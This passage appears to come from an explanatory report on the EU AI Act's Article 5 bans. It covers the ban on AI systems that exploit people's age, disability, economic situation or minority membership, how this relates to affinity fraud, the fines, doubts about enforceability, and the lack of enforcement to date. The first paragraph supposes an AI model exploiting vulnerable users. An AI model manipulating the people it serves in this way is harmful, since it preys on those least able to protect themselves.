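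A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions ethnic and religious minorities among the people whose situation may make them easier to exploit. This ban comes closer to addressing affinity fraud than the rest of Article 5, but a user's membership of a minority does not by itself show that an assistant exploited them.

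Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. Srivastav and colleagues argue that the bans will be hard to enforce because they depend on detection methods that don't yet exist. The bans became enforceable in August 2025, and about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI labs, a separate matter, as the first test of whether the EU would enforce its AI rules.
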